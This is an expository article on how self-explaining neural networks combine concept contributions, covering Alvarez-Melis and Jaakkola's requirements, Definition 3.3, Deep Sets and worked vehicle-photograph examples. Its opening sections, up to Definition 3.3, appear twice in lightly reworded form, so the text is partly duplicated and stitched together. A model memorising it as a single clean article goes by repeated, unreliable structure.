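# How interpretable models should combine concept contributions: permutation invariance, non-interaction and sign preservation

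## What is an aggregation function, and where do the three requirements come from?

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that make predictions using properties a person can name. An ordinary neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through layers of numbers with no obvious meaning, but a concept-based model includes a layer whose numbers measure these properties. One number may record how strongly the photograph shows wheels, and the model uses it with others like it to decide whether the photograph shows a vehicle. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees of presence.

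The model then has to turn the concept numbers into a prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, a common design, this last step takes only those numbers as input. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a model whose first part estimates concept probabilities, such as the probability that an image contains a "red" object, and whose second part maps these estimates linearly to a label, "apple" or "pear". A user who notices that the colour estimate is wrong can overwrite it and get a new prediction.

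Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a design with one more moving part, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). Besides the concept numbers, it computes a weight for each concept, and it computes these weights afresh for every input. A concept encoder produces the concept activations: h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in input x. A second network, the parametrizer, produces the relevances: θ_i(x) is the weight that the model gives concept i for this particular input. Their product, z_i = θ_i(x)h_i(x), is the contribution of concept i. The aggregation function g then turns the k contributions into the output:

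f(x) = g(z_1, …, z_k)

Suppose a model scores photographs for the class "vehicle" using three concepts: wheels, grass and headlights. For one photograph, the activations are h = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the relevances are θ = (2, −1, 3). The contributions are then z = (1.8, −0.5, 0.6), and if g simply adds them, the score is 1.9. Wheels contribute the most, and grass lowers the score. Headlights have the largest relevance but contribute only a third as much as wheels, because the photograph barely shows any. Ranking concepts by relevance can therefore give a different order from ranking them by contribution. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove a concept in their tests by setting its relevance to zero. Doing this for wheels lowers the score to 0.1.

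With several classes, each concept has a separate relevance for each class, and the explanation normally concerns the class the model predicts.

The terminology varies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola sometimes call θ_i(x) a relevance and sometimes an influence score. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), who extended the design to time series in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, call these terms generalised coefficients and call g a "link function". The name "link function" is unfortunate because statisticians already use it for the function that maps the expected outcome to a weighted sum of the inputs in a generalised linear model.

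### From linear regression to a general g

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not start from neural networks. They started from linear regression,

f(x) = θ_0 + θ_1x_1 + … + θ_nx_n,

and asked what makes it interpretable. They give three reasons. The inputs x_i have a clear anchor in observation, for instance because someone measured them. Each coefficient θ_i tells the reader in which direction and how strongly its feature moves the prediction. And the model adds up the terms θ_ix_i, so that a person can read the impact of one feature without having to untangle it from the others. The rest of their construction loosens the model step by step while trying to keep these three advantages.

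The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, with a neural network computing θ(x). A feature can then count in favour of an outcome in one case and against it in another. But the paper notes that without further constraints the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable, since all the complexity can go into computing the coefficients. It therefore adds a training penalty that keeps θ(x) nearly constant among similar inputs, so that around any one input the model behaves roughly like an ordinary linear regression.

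In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer disagrees with this and recommends rejection partly for that reason. The reviewer writes that replacing a coefficient with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the stability penalty limits the interpretable part of the model to a very small region around the current input. This objection concerns the relevances rather than the aggregation, but it still matters here because the requirements on g do not restrict how the model computes the contributions.

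In the second step concepts replace the raw inputs. For a table with a dozen well-chosen columns this is unnecessary, and h(x) = x will do. For images it matters a good deal. People do not understand a picture pixel by pixel, and explanations in terms of pixels tend to be noisy and can change when nothing of substance in the picture has changed. A doctor looking at a scan for signs of cancer attends to how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and those are the natural units for an explanation. The model becomes

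f(x) = θ_1(x)h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

with k small enough for a person to take in the whole list.

The framework deliberately leaves open where the concepts come from. They can be sums over groups of inputs, detectors hand-built by experts, distances to typical examples, or representations the model learns. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask that they preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and be immediately understandable to people. They train the encoder so that the input can be reconstructed, encourage it to use few concepts at a time, and describe each concept by the training examples that activate it most. On images of handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to detect diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. Another consisted largely of stylised 2s and counted against the model's prediction for one of the digits shown. These interpretations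 were made after the concepts were learned, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that giving a learned concept a meaning is subjective.

The third step replaces the model's sum with a general function g(z_1, …, z_k). The justification is thin, namely that a more general g gives a more flexible class of functions. According to the architecture table in the appendix, g was still a sum in every model trained for the experiments, which covered recidivism risk scores, standard benchmark tables, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The requirements on g therefore began as conditions on an untested generalisation, and no result in the 2018 paper shows whether another g would have worked better or worse.

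### The three informal requirements

An arbitrary g would undo everything the earlier steps were careful to keep, since a deep network is also a function of k numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore list what g should do if θ(x) is to keep its meaning in relation to h(x):

1. It should be permutation invariant, that is, give the same output however one reorders its arguments. The stated purpose is to eliminate "higher order uninterpretable effects" that come from the relative position of the arguments.
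2. It should isolate the effect of each individual h_i(x) on the output, for example by avoiding multiplicative interactions between concepts.
3. It should preserve the sign and the relative magnitude of the impact of the relevances θ_i(x).

That is nearly all they write about them. Each requirement gets a clause, and the list as a whole gets one sentence.

The second and third requirements come from the discussion of linear regression. Isolation restates the point about adding terms without mixing up their effects, and preservation of sign and magnitude restates the point about coefficients that show direction and strength. Permutation invariance does not correspond to any of the three reasons. A sum is automatically permutation invariant, so this requirement needs to be stated separately only when g may be something other than a sum.

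The third requirement refers to the relevances, but g receives the contributions. As long as activations lie between 0 and 1, the two have the same sign whenever the concept is present. But SENN does not confine activations to that range. SENN's experiments on the benchmark tables used the raw columns as concepts, after rescaling them by mean and variance, so some activations were almost inevitably negative. A negative relevance times a negative activation is a positive contribution, so a faithful g raises the output, although a person who looks only at the relevance would expect it to fall. Requirements on g can protect the sign of the contribution but not the sign of the relevance by itself, because g does not receive the relevance separately.

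### Definition 3.3

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola announce that they will formalise "these intuitive desiderata" in the section that follows. What follows is their Definition 3.3, under which a self-explaining prediction model is a function of the form f(x) = g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x)) with these properties:

- **P1:** g is monotone and completely additively separable.
- **P2:** for every contribution z_i, the partial derivative ∂g/∂z_i is at least 0.
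- **P3:** θ is locally difference-bounded by h, which is the stability condition behind the training penalty.
- **P4:** h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5:** k is small.

Only P1 and P2 restrict the aggregation function. The authors do not spell out additive separability, but the usual meaning is that g equals a constant plus a sum of functions of one argument each:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + g_1(z_1) + … + g_k(z_k)

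Read with P2, "monotone" means the output never falls when a contribution rises. P4 and P5 depend on the application, as the authors acknowledge, and whether k = 20 is small can't be calculated.

The definition also specifies that an explanation is the set of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)), which does not include the function g. For the photograph above, the pairs are (0.9, 2) for wheels, (0.5, −1) for grass and (0.2, 3) for headlights. A person given these pairs will presumably multiply the two numbers in each and add the results, and will get the model's reasoning right only if g does something close to that. I think this is the best argument for restricting g at all, though the paper does not make it in these terms.

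## What is an aggregation function, and where do the three requirements come from?

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that make predictions using properties a person can name. An ordinary neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through layers of numbers with no obvious meaning, but a concept-based model includes a layer whose numbers each represent one of these properties. One number may record how strongly the photograph shows wheels, and the model uses it with others like it to decide whether the photograph shows a vehicle. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) give this example in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* and define a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees of presence.

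The model then has to turn the concept numbers into a prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, a common design, this last step uses only those numbers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a model that first estimates concept probabilities, such as the probability that an image contains a "red" object, and then maps them linearly to a label, "apple" or "pear". A user who notices that the model has misjudged the colour can overwrite that probability and get a new prediction.

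Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a design with one more moving part, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). Besides the concept numbers, it computes a weight for each concept, and it computes these weights afresh for every input. A concept encoder produces the concept activations: h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in input x. A second network, the parametrizer, produces the relevances: θ_i(x) is the weight that the model gives concept i for this particular input. Their product, z_i = θ_i(x)h_i(x), is the contribution of concept i. The aggregation function g then turns the k contributions into the output:

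f(x) = g(z_1, …, z_k)

Suppose a model scores photographs for the class "vehicle" using three concepts, which are wheels, grass and headlights. For one photograph, the activations are h = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the relevances are θ = (2, −1, 3). Multiplying each activation by its relevance gives the contributions z = (1.8, −0.5, 0.6), and if g simply adds them, the score is 1.9. Wheels account for most of the score, and grass lowers it. Headlights have the largest relevance but contribute only a third as much as wheels, because the photograph barely shows any. Ranking concepts by relevance can therefore give a different order from ranking them by contribution, so a reader needs to know which ranking is shown. A concept can be removed from the model by setting its relevance to zero, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do in their tests. Removing wheels this way lowers the score to 0.1.

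When there are several classes, each concept has a separate relevance for each class, and the explanation is normally about the class the model predicts.

Terminology varies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call θ_i(x) a relevance in some places and an influence score in others. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), who extended the design to time series in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, use the term "generalised coefficients" and call g a "link function". The latter name is unfortunate because statisticians already use it for the function that maps the expected outcome to a weighted sum of the inputs in a generalised linear model.

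### From linear regression to a general g

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took linear regression as their starting point,

f(x) = θ_0 + θ_1x_1 + … + θ_nx_n,

and asked what makes it interpretable. They give three reasons. The inputs x_i have a clear anchor in observation, for instance because someone measured them. Each coefficient θ_i tells the reader in which direction and how strongly its feature moves the prediction. And the model adds up the terms θ_ix_i, so that a person can read the impact of one feature without having to untangle it from the others. The rest of their construction loosens the model step by step while trying to keep these advantages.

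The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, with a neural network computing θ(x). A feature can then count in favour of an outcome in one case and against it in another. But without further constraints, according to the paper, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. A training penalty therefore keeps θ(x) nearly constant among similar inputs, so that around any one input the model behaves roughly like an ordinary linear regression.

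One of the public reviews from NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, rated it below the acceptance threshold, partly because the reviewer was not persuaded by this. The reviewer argued that replacing a coefficient with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the limit on how fast θ(x) may change confines the interpretable part of the model to a very small region around the current input. The objection concerns the relevances, not the aggregation, but it still matters for any requirement on g, because such a requirement does not limit how the model computes the contributions.

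In the second step concepts replace the raw inputs. For a table with a dozen well-chosen columns this is unnecessary, and h(x) = x will do. For images it matters a good deal. People do not understand a picture pixel by pixel, and explanations in terms of pixels tend to be noisy and can shift with artefacts that nobody would notice. A doctor looking at a scan for signs of cancer attends to how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and those are the natural units for an explanation. The model becomes

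f(x) = θ_1(x)h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

with k small enough for a person to take in the whole list.

The concepts can be sums over groups of inputs, detectors that experts build by hand, distances to typical examples, or representations that the model learns. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and each have a meaning people can grasp immediately. They train the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the input from the concepts, encourage it to use few concepts at a time, and describe each concept by the training examples that activate it most. On images of handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to detect diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. Another consisted largely of stylised 2s and counted against the model's prediction for one of the digits. These are after-the-fact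 interpretations, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that grounding a learned concept is subjective.

The third step replaces the sum with a general function g(z_1, …, z_k). The 2018 paper gives only a thin justification for this, which is that a more general g gives a more flexible class of functions. According to the appendix, g was a sum in every model trained in the experiments, which covered recidivism risk scores, standard benchmark tables, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The requirements on g therefore began as conditions on an untested generalisation, and no result in the paper indicates whether another g would have worked better or worse.

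### The three informal requirements

An arbitrary g would undo everything the earlier steps were careful to keep, since g could itself be a deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore list what g should do if θ(x) is to keep its meaning in relation to h(x):

1. It should be permutation invariant, that is, give the same output however one reorders its arguments. The purpose is to eliminate "higher order uninterpretable effects" that come from the relative position of the arguments.
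2. It should isolate the effect of each individual h_i(x) on the output, for example by avoiding multiplicative interactions between concepts.
3. It should preserve the sign and the relative magnitude of the impact of the relevances θ_i(x).

That is nearly all they write about the matter. The whole list takes up one sentence of the paper.

The second and third requirements come from the discussion of linear regression. Isolation restates the point about adding terms without mixing up their effects, and preservation of sign and magnitude restates the point about coefficients that show direction and strength. Permutation invariance was not part of that discussion because a sum always has this property. It has to be required separately only when g may be something other than a sum.

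The third requirement refers to the relevances, whereas g receives the contributions. As long as activations lie between 0 and 1, a contribution has the same sign as its relevance wherever the concept is present. But SENN does not restrict activations to that range. For the benchmark tables, the concepts were the raw columns, rescaled by mean and variance, so some activations were bound to be negative. A negative relevance times a negative activation is a positive contribution, which makes a plain sum go up, although a person who looks only at the relevance would expect it to go down. Conditions on g can protect the sign of the contribution but not the sign of the relevance by itself, because g never receives the relevance separately.

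### Definition 3.3

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola announce that they will formalise "these intuitive desiderata" in the next section of the paper. What follows there is Definition 3.3, under which a self-explaining prediction model is a function of the form f(x) = g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x)) with these properties:

- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable.
- P2: for every contribution z_i, the partial derivative ∂g/∂z_i is at least 0.
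- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h, which is the stability condition behind the training penalty.
- P4: h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: k is small.

Only P1 and P2 restrict the aggregation function. The authors do not spell out additive separability, but the usual meaning is that g equals a constant plus a sum of functions of one argument each:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + g_1(z_1) + … + g_k(z_k)

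Given P2, "monotone" means the output never falls when a contribution rises. P4 and P5 depend on the application, as the paper acknowledges, and no calculation will settle whether k = 20 is small.

The definition also specifies that an explanation is the set of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)). For the photograph above, that is (0.9, 2) for wheels, (0.5, −1) for grass and (0.2, 3) for headlights. The explanation does not include the function g, so a person who receives the three pairs will presumably multiply each pair and add the results, and will get the model's reasoning right only if g does something close to that. This is probably the best argument for restricting g, though the paper does not make it in these terms.

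The formal properties P1 to P5 do not match the three informal requirements. Additive separability covers non-interaction. Monotonicity and P2 cover part of sign preservation, since they fix the direction in which a contribution can move the output, but they still allow a g that ignores a contribution. None of the five properties concerns the order of the arguments. The paper proves no theorem linking the two lists in either direction, and its own example shows that P1 and P2 do not imply all three requirements. As an alternative to plain addition, it offers affine functions, g(z_1, …, z_k) = A_1z_1 + … + A_kz_k with positive weights A_i. These satisfy P1 and P2, but swapping two arguments generally changes the output unless the weights are all equal.

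It is hard to tell whether Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola dropped permutation invariance on purpose. On their conference poster, they define g as "monotone and completely additive" and increasing in each z_i, again without mentioning order. Marcinkevičs and Vogt restate the conditions in an appendix and also omit permutation invariance. They tighten P2 to a strict inequality, so every contribution has to make some difference.

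### Aggregation in practice

Most concept-based models combine concept contributions with a sum or something close to it. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) divides interpretable models into a backbone that computes an internal representation, a concept encoding map that turns the representation into concepts, and a concept composition map that turns the concepts into a prediction. He writes that in most work on interpretability the composition map is "a simple linear model", and gives as examples SENNs, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders (networks that break down another model's internal representation into many rarely active features).

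Barbiero's exceptions include neural additive models, which pass each concept through its own small network and add up the results, so they give up linearity but keep additivity. Concept embedding predictors represent each concept as a vector and rescale it by the concept's activation. Mixtures of linear models compute several linear predictions and weight each by the probability of selecting that model. Barbiero cites SENN both as a mixture and as a linear model, and both descriptions fit. For a single input, its output is a sum of activations weighted by fixed relevances, but the relevances change from one input to the next.

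Barbiero's overview is a short passage in a paper about notation and gives no count, so "most" is an expert's impression. Other recent descriptions mostly agree with it but are a little more hedged. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes concept bottleneck models as combining their concepts through a "simple (often linear) predictor", while *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the typical choice as a linear layer or a neural network. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies SENN with a dot product of relevances and concepts as the aggregator, which is again the plain sum. Steerling-8B, which Barbiero describes as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, has a linear final layer too, though that layer also receives a residual that the concepts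 do not capture.

Convenience explains some of this, but the linear form also makes different measures of a concept's contribution agree. Kůr and colleagues compare three: the change in output when the concept is removed from the full set, the change when it is added to an empty set, and the concept's value times the slope of the output. If the function from concepts to output is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, all three give the same number, and the contributions plus a baseline sum exactly to the output. With the relevances for the photograph held fixed, removing wheels lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.1, adding wheels alone raises it from 0 to 1.8, and slope times value is 2 × 0.9, so each method gives 1.8. If the function is curved, the three results can differ and the contributions may not add up to the output. Kůr and colleagues bound this error by the function's curvature and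 the size of the concept values.

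## Why should the order of the concepts not matter?

In a plain sum the order of the terms makes no difference. The first requirement of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola extends this to every aggregation function. Formally, g is permutation invariant if

g(z_1, …, z_k) = g(z_π(1), …, z_π(k))

for all contributions z_1, …, z_k and every permutation π, meaning every reordering of the positions 1 to k. Mathematicians also call such functions symmetric. The three contributions from the vehicle photograph, (1.8, −0.5, 0.6), can stand in six orders, and g has to give the same output for all six. With 20 concepts there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but nobody has to go through them. Swaps between neighbours can produce any order, so it is enough to show that swapping two neighbouring arguments never changes the output.

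Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write little about why position should not matter, but a reason follows from their definition of an explanation as the set of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)). A set has no order, so the explanation leaves out any effect of position on the output. In practice each pair will come with the name of its concept, but a reader would need to know g to work out the position from the name, and g is not part of the explanation either.

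Permutation invariance also means that two concepts with equal contributions to the same prediction have equal effects on it, which matters to anyone comparing two lines of an explanation. Suppose wheels and headlights both contribute 0.6 and grass contributes −0.5. Setting wheels to zero leaves (0, −0.5, 0.6), and setting headlights to zero leaves (0.6, −0.5, 0). These are the same numbers in a different order, so a permutation-invariant g gives the same output for both, and removing either concept changes the output by the same amount.

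### What the requirement rules out

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates a running state after each. Take a very small one that adds each new contribution to its state and resets the state to zero whenever it would become negative:

s_new = max(0, s_old + z_i)

If it reads wheels, grass and headlights in that order, the state goes from 1.8 to 1.3 to 1.9. If it reads grass first, the state goes from 0 to 1.8 to 2.4. Grass lowers the state by 0.5 in the first order and does not lower it in the second, although the explanation lists the pair (0.5, −1) for grass both times.

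The order of the concepts is usually arbitrary. It may come from the columns of a file, and for learned concepts it depends on the random initialization. Search engines have a similar problem, though their orders are less arbitrary. Pasumarthi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive Document Interaction Networks for Permutation Equivariant Ranking*, point out that ranking models built on recurrent networks require an ordered list of documents from an earlier retrieval step. They want the final ranking to be independent of that order so that it does not inherit the earlier step's mistakes.

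A recurrent network may not learn from examples that order is irrelevant. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) trained several models to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on up to 100 digits given as text and up to 50 given as images of handwriting. Two standard recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, did far worse on the longer lists than a model that processes each digit separately and adds the results. The task favoured that model, since addition is built into it. The experiment also varied the length of the list and not its order, so it is only indirect evidence about order.

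The requirement also excludes weights tied to positions. An ordinary neural-network layer has a separate weight for each input, so it generally fails.

### What symmetric functions can still do

Many permutation-invariant functions are unsuitable for aggregation, including the median and the variance. The negative of the sum is also permutation invariant, even though every positive contribution lowers it, so permutation invariance does not guarantee that signs are preserved.

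Zaheer and colleagues found a general form for symmetric functions:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = ρ(φ(z_1) + … + φ(z_k))

The same function φ turns each contribution into one or more numbers. The model adds these across all the contributions, component by component, and a second function ρ turns the totals into the output. Any function of this form is symmetric, because the order of the terms does not affect the totals. The converse, that every symmetric function has this form, is harder to prove and holds only under certain conditions.

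For real-valued contributions, Zaheer and colleagues prove this when g is continuous and the number of contributions, k, is fixed. Their proof uses φ(z) = (1, z, z², …, z^k). Summing φ over the contributions gives their number, their sum, the sum of their squares and so on up to the k-th powers. These totals determine the contributions except for their order, so ρ can compute from them anything that does not depend on order. The proof covers contributions between 0 and 1. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) extend the result to all real numbers and show that k components are enough, even if some lists have fewer than k contributions.

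Some functions of k numbers need a φ with at least k components. The mean needs only one, but Wagstaff and colleagues prove that no continuous φ and ρ can express the maximum with fewer than k. Zaheer and colleagues also give a version of the theorem in which φ outputs a single number, for elements from a countable collection such as the fractions. According to Wagstaff and colleagues, this version has little practical value, because some functions then require a φ that is discontinuous at every point, which no neural network can represent. When they trained networks to find the median of a list, adding components reduced the error only up to a certain number, which grew roughly linearly with the length of the list. That number stayed below k, probably because the networks learned to estimate the median for lists like those they had seen rather than compute it exactly.

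The theorem is rather discouraging for interpretability because the function ρ can be a deep network. Zaheer and colleagues propose neural networks for both φ and ρ. Permutation invariance alone therefore allows almost everything the requirements on g were supposed to prevent, as long as the network does not use the order of the concepts.

The product is a simple case. For two contributions, take φ(z) = (z, z²) and call the two totals a and b. Then

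z_1z_2 = (a² − b)/2

With wheels at 1.8 and headlights at 0.6, a is 2.4, b is 3.6 and the output is 1.08, which equals 1.8 × 0.6. The product is symmetric, but the effect of wheels depends on headlights. Replacing wheels by zero lowers the output by 1.08 here, but by only 0.36 if headlights contribute 0.2. If grass is included at −0.5, the product of all three concepts is −0.54, so removing wheels raises the output to zero. Wheels then have a negative effect despite their positive contribution, because the contribution of grass is negative.

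People do use products of this kind. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a general theory of interpretability, describes a user who judges an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore gives "small and round" the value 0.27. Such a rule may be perfectly understandable to someone who can see it, but a list of separate contributions does not convey it.

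The maximum also lets contributions interact, though less visibly. For the photograph it is 1.8. Removing headlights changes nothing, since wheels already set the output. If wheels contributed zero, the output would be 0.6, and removing headlights would lower it to zero. So headlights have an effect of 0 or 0.6 depending on wheels. Although the exact maximum needs k components, one is enough to get as close as anyone could wish. The function

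(1/t) log(e^(t·z_1) + … + e^(t·z_k))

exceeds the maximum by at most (log k)/t, and with t = 10 it differs from 1.8 by less than a millionth for this photograph. A small φ is therefore no guarantee against interaction.

A model can have either symmetry or non-interaction without the other. Deep Sets is symmetric, and the product and the maximum show that it can represent interactions between elements. Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) write in *On permutation-invariant neural networks* that the architecture neglects the relationships between elements, because it transforms each element independently before aggregating them. This is true of φ, but ρ then mixes the elements. Other symmetric designs mix them earlier. Pasumarthi and colleagues use attention, which weights each document by its similarity to another one, because they want documents to influence each other's scores. If the input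 documents change places, the scores change places with them and are otherwise the same.

### When the number of concepts varies

A SENN has a fixed number of concepts, k, so the choice between the sum and the mean hardly matters. The mean is the sum divided by k, so it gives the same output if the relevances are k times as large. The choice does matter when someone adds or drops a concept, or compares models with different numbers of concepts.

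Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, a theory of models whose inputs vary in size, distinguish two ways of treating a short list as equivalent to a longer one. One appends zeros, and the other repeats every element the same number of times. Applied to the contributions from the photograph, they give these outputs:

| Aggregation | Original three | A fourth contribution of 0 | Every contribution twice |
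|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Maximum | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Product | −0.54 | 0 | 0.29 |

All four functions are symmetric, so permutation invariance does not help to choose between them. *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025), a paper on models that learn from sets of observations, describes averaging as invariant to the size of the set. This holds only when the set grows by repetition. A new element that differs from the current mean changes the mean, so adding a zero usually changes it.

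For a list of concepts, appending a zero is the more natural operation. If an absent concept contributes zero, a photograph without a traffic light should get the same score whether or not the model has a traffic-light concept. The sum has this property, but the mean doesn't, because every irrelevant concept on the list dilutes the others. The mean also makes removing a concept ambiguous. The sum is 0.1 whether wheels stay on the list with a contribution of zero or are taken off it, but the mean is 0.1/3, or about 0.03, in the first case and 0.1/2 = 0.05 in the second.

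However, the sum counts duplicate concepts twice. If a model has two concepts that both detect wheels and gives each the full relevance, the score rises by another 1.8. Training can correct this by dividing the relevance between them, but then each concept looks less important in the explanation than wheels are.

The mean is sometimes the better choice. In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) predict a product's sales from its customer reviews, which can number from 1 to 55. The simplest version of their model scores each review, averages the scores and passes the average through a curve that a person can inspect. The average does not grow merely because a product has many reviews. Since the number of reviews may well help predict sales, the model receives it as a separate input. Cotter and colleagues note that with this extra input, the sum and the mean can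 express the same functions.

### Positively weighted affine maps

Few people would want the third customer review to count for more because it is third. The function g should treat even concepts as different as wheels and grass the same way, because it receives their contributions. In these, θ_i(x) has already weighted each concept by how much it matters for this input. If g applied a second set of weights, the explanation would leave out part of the weighting.

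This happens with the weighted sums that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = A_1z_1 + … + A_kz_k, with every A_i positive

Such a map is additive and strictly monotone, but swapping two contributions z_i and z_j lowers the output by

(A_i − A_j)(z_i − z_j)

which is zero for all possible contributions only if A_i = A_j. The map is therefore permutation invariant only if all its weights are equal. An added constant would make no difference.

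With A = (1, 1, 4), the contributions from the photograph give an output of 1.8 − 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.7. Swapping the first and third contributions changes the output to 0.6 − 0.5 + 4 × 1.8 = 7.3. The explanation for the original photograph is the same as before, so a reader will rank wheels first with 1.8 and headlights second with 0.6. But removing wheels lowers the model's output by 1.8, while removing headlights lowers it by 2.4. The explanation therefore has the two in the wrong order, as it would for any A_3 above 3, because wheels contribute three times as much as headlights before g applies its weights.

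The repair is simple. Define new relevances θ′_i(x) = A_iθ_i(x) and let g be a plain sum:

A_1θ_1(x)h_1(x) + … + A_kθ_k(x)h_k(x) = θ′_1(x)h_1(x) + … + θ′_k(x)h_k(x)

The relevances for the photograph become (2, −1, 12), and the contributions become (1.8, −0.5, 2.4). The output is still 3.7, but headlights now come first in the explanation. Because the A_i are positive, no relevance changes sign. The stability condition on θ also still holds, with its bound multiplied by at most the largest weight.

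The two models make the same prediction for every input, so the weights in g add no flexibility as long as the network that computes the relevances can rescale its outputs.

If training learns the weights along with the relevances, the explanation is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying A_1 by ten and dividing θ_1(x) by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but the contribution listed for wheels falls from 1.8 to 0.18. The data determine only the product A_iθ_i(x), so they cannot be used to tell which list of contributions is right.

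The weighted map also conflicts with the training penalty in the 2018 paper, which is meant to make θ_i(x) match the slope of the output with respect to h_i(x). With a weighted g and constant relevances, that slope is A_iθ_i, which for headlights is 12 when the relevance is 3. If the three concepts were three columns of a table, the penalty term for this model would be 9, even though its relevances are stable. After the repair, it would be 0.

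Another option is to leave the weights in g and print them next to the pairs. Readers would have to multiply three numbers instead of two, but they would get the right effects. Permutation invariance is thus one way to make the explanation complete, with the advantage that no weights need to be printed.

Whether a model violates the requirement can depend on how g is defined. The linear final layer of a concept bottleneck model usually has a different weight for each concept, so if g is that layer applied to the concept activations, it is not symmetric. But the weights can also be treated as relevances that are the same for every input. The arguments of g are then the contributions, and g is a plain sum. This second description fits the SENN framework, and the model satisfies the requirement under it.

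### Relabelling the concepts

Permutation invariance requires much more than an output that stays the same when the concepts are renumbered along with their weights. If we list the concepts of the weighted model in reverse, as headlights, grass and wheels, and reverse the weights too, the contributions become (0.6, −0.5, 1.8) and the weights become (4, 1, 1). The output is still 2.4 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 3.7. Every model gives the same output after this kind of renumbering, including the recurrent network, provided that it still reads wheels first under their new number.

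Villar and Hogg (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call symmetries of this kind passive. They come from arbitrary choices in how people represent the data, such as the numbering of the nodes in a graph. They hold exactly, because the choices have nothing to do with how the data were produced. Permutation invariance of g is a stronger condition, because g stays fixed while the contributions change places. This condition follows the general definition in Barbiero and colleagues, where a function f is invariant under a group of transformations if f(T(z)) = f(z) for every transformation T in the group and every input z. The absolute value is invariant under a change of sign.

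If we swap the contributions of wheels and headlights and keep g fixed, we describe a different photograph, in which headlights contribute 1.8 and wheels 0.6. Permutation invariance requires both photographs to get the same score. A plain sum gives both 1.9, while the weighted map gives one 3.7 and the other 7.3.

The requirement would also no longer rule out any function if g received each concept's name along with its contribution. Any function of k numbered arguments can be rewritten as a symmetric function of named pairs such as (wheels, 1.8), because the names identify the arguments. The weighted map would then meet the requirement, since it could apply the weight 4 to the "headlights" contribution wherever that pair appeared in the list.

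## Why should concepts not interact inside the aggregation?

The product and the maximum ignore the order of the concepts but let them interact. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's second requirement excludes such functions. Its formal version, complete additive separability, rules out all interactions, including the one in the maximum, which involves no multiplication.

With φ_i for the function that belongs to concept i, the additive form is

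g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + φ_1(z_1) + … + φ_k(z_k)

The functions φ_i may be curved and may differ between concepts, whereas Deep Sets applies the same φ to every concept.

Only complete separability rules out all interaction between concepts. Calculus Subwiki's *Additively separable function*, an online reference page, distinguishes it from partial separability, in which the arguments fall into groups and only the groups are separate. For example, the function z_1z_2 + z_3 is partially separable. If z_1, z_2 and z_3 represent wheels, headlights and grass, then grass has its own effect, but wheels and headlights still interact.

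The same page warns that separability depends on the coordinates. Let s = z_1 + z_2 and d = z_1 − z_2. Then

z_1z_2 = (s² − d²)/4

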